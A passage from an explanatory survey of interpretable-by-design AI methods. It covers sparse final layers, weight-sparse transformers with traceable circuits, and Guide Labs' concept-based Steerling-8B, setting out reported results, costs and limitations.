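| Ten kinds of scene | Ordinary | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Ten kinds of scene | Sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

With the ordinary layer, an auditor of the film-review classifier who studied the five strongest features would be studying a set that barely beats guessing, and removing all five would hardly change the accuracy. This is the same problem as the two cues that hide each other, but with hundreds of cues. The sparse layer does not have this problem, though it lowered the scene classifier's accuracy by almost six points.

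Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the classifier's behaviour. Online workers saw pictures representing five features that the layer used for some class, with their weights, but not the name of the class. They chose which of three photographs the classifier would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, and guessing would give 33%. Some of this gap is expected, because five features are a much larger share of the 25 used in the sparse layer than of the 2,048 used in the ordinary one.

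The method also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. Developers had retrained a classifier of toxic comments so that it would stop treating mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Wong and colleagues gave the classifier a sparse final layer, read the list of features it used, and found that it treated those words as evidence *against* toxicity. Adding "christianity" to a toxic comment could make the classifier accept it. In the three examples they print, the score fell by only 0.03 to 0.06, which changed the verdict because the comments were already close to the cut-off.

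However, making a layer sparse does not explain its features. Each feature is computed through all the earlier layers, and one that looks like "horse" could combine the animal with the watermark. If the earlier layers use faint patterns, the short list of features will contain them too.

Combining a sparse layer with adversarial training may not give the full benefit of both. With a sparse layer, the ordinary ImageNet network reached 69.8% accuracy, out of a possible 72.2%, using ten features per class, while the adversarially trained one reached only 45.8% out of a possible 60.0%. The adversarially trained network's features may be easier to recognize, but its answers seem to depend on more of them. This comparison is rough because the two layers may not have kept the same number of features.

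### Language models with most weights set to zero

Developers have to change the whole network to make the earlier layers readable as well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table of parameters and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

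The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the model was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later component uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type from the second.

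Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had seen is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description.

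Gao and colleagues studied three circuits closely, and each took about a day of a researcher's work to understand. The bracket circuit is less isolated than it looks in the small diagram, since 283 connections link its six main channels to the rest of the model. The researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task beforehand.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, dropped the requirement of a known task and asked whether single weights have a meaning. For each weight, they found the places in a text where removing it changed the model's predictions most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false. To score a description, they restored the weight only where the code returned true:

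*effect recovered = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)*

A description passed if restoring the weight only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%, and the description applied to at most half the text. It had to meet all three conditions reliably on ten new samples of text.

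By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a valid description. The fairest comparison is between two models with the same design and training text, one sparse (9.6%) and one ordinary (1.5%). Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no valid description. The true share may be higher, because the code could only test nearby words and could not express something like "this refers to a person". Even a valid description only covers when a weight matters, not what it computes.

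Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. At that rate, the sparse equivalent of a model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method ever to produce a leading model. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

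Researchers have suggested using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for which quotation mark to use and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon. A bridged model could be limited to one important subject, such as deception, which would take less compute. But this still means inspecting a model after training, and someone has to choose the subject.

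### A language model built around named concepts

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model with 8 billion parameters, leaves most of the network alone and adds a readable stage near the end. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the Guide Labs team began with a list of 33,732 concepts that an automatic process had extracted from millions of documents, and had another program mark which concepts occur in each passage of the training text. The model learns to detect these concepts, along with 101,196 unnamed ones that it discovers during training. Its score for each possible next token is an exact sum:

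*score = (named concepts) + (discovered concepts) + (remainder)*

This considerably weakens the scale argument. At a minute each, one person could read all 134,928 concepts in little more than a year. Interactions are also simpler, because the concepts' contributions to a token's score are added together at this stage, so no pair can have an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. The list of named concepts also stays the same if someone retrains the model, unlike the lists that sparse autoencoders produce.

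In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained models of several sizes with and without the concept stage and found nearly the same performance. They call the difference a "fixed tax" that does not grow with the model. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 49.3% for DeepSeek 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, all of which used at least twice the training compute. These are small models by current standards. In the Guide Labs team's later and more detailed study, the largest models in the paired comparison used about 1/250 of Steerling-8B's compute, so the tax at 8 billion parameters, let alone at the size of a leading model, is an extrapolation.

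How much of the model is readable depends on what one counts. On its release in February 2026, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) put the share of the output that comes from concepts at over 84%, and Guide Labs' researchers later reported 87.6%. They calculate it from the sizes of the three parts:

*share = (|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |remainder|)*

The figure includes discovered concepts that nobody has named, and it can be high even when the concepts contribute nothing overall. If the named concepts add 5 to a token's score, the discovered ones subtract 5, and the remainder adds 1, the formula gives 91%, even though the concepts cancel out and the whole score comes from the remainder.

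The figure also describes only the last step. The concept stage holds about 4% of the model's parameters, and the other 96% determine which concepts become active. Those earlier layers could compute a rule like the bank's, which rejects applicants with a certain postcode and a certain phone, and the rule could then appear at the end as a single discovered concept. A short list of concepts could therefore still contain a complicated feature.

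### Whether information can bypass the names

The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to reproduce, so the three parts always add up to the activations that the model would have used anyway. Training therefore has to encourage the model to pass information through the concepts, because the design doesn't force it to. Guide Labs' researchers do this partly by deleting the remainder at random during training. They also tried removing it altogether in a smaller model, but decided to keep it after accuracy on a test of common sense levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for a model that kept the remainder. Guide Labs reports that deleting the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B has only a small effect on several tests, which is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on it heavily for those tasks. The model could still depend on the remainder in cases too rare to affect an average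 score.

A pseudonymous forum comment on the release, also headed *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look readable even if the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this is wrong about the last step, because each concept's contribution is part of the sum that produces the output. A more serious possibility is that a concept affects the output but has the wrong label. Guide Labs' researchers give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, which anyone relying on the label would miss.

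One of their experiments shows how easily a developer who watches only test scores could miss this. Early in training, they replace some of the model's guesses about which concepts are present with the correct labels, so that it has less opportunity to store other information in those guesses. When they phased out the correct labels completely in a smaller model, its test scores did not suffer, but an AI judge's rating of how well the concepts matched their names stalled near 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching about 3.7. Steerling-8B finished at 3.77 after a final stage of training that did phase out the labels, so the drift is avoidable.

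They also penalize overlap between the named and discovered concepts, but the penalty detects only linear relationships. The overlap rose sharply late in the main training run, and further training reduced it by only 19%.

The concept labels are imperfect. Guide Labs' researchers showed people the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognizable concept, and in 17% they judged the words incoherent. In a follow-up with 34 concepts, people rated the automatic labels slightly above labels that other people had written. These results are evidence that the labels describe the training text, but the studies did not test what the model stores under each label.

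Intervening on the concepts is a better test. After the main training run, the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations. This worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. After extra training for steering, it scored 1.15 out of 2 on a combined measure of relevance and fluency, about the same as describing the concept in the prompt had scored earlier.

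### Whether unfamiliar features should be allowed

A method that removes unfamiliar features may also remove useful knowledge. For example, adversarial training may remove a faint sign of disease along with the marks a scanner leaves on its images. A model restricted to named concepts would likewise miss any useful feature its makers hadn't thought to name.

Guide Labs replies that Steerling-8B does not ban such features, since it has three times as many places for discovered concepts as for named ones. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of concepts that the model learned without labels, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode (text that a computer has garbled). These examples show that the model can learn concepts that are not on its list, although any example the company could describe had to be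 one that people were able to name.

The reply is a convincing defence of the model's abilities, but it weakens the answer to the comprehension argument. If the model can invent concepts, some of them may mean nothing to people, because nothing in its training requires them to be understandable. Someone still has to work out what the 101,196 discovered concepts stand for, as with the latents of a sparse autoencoder.
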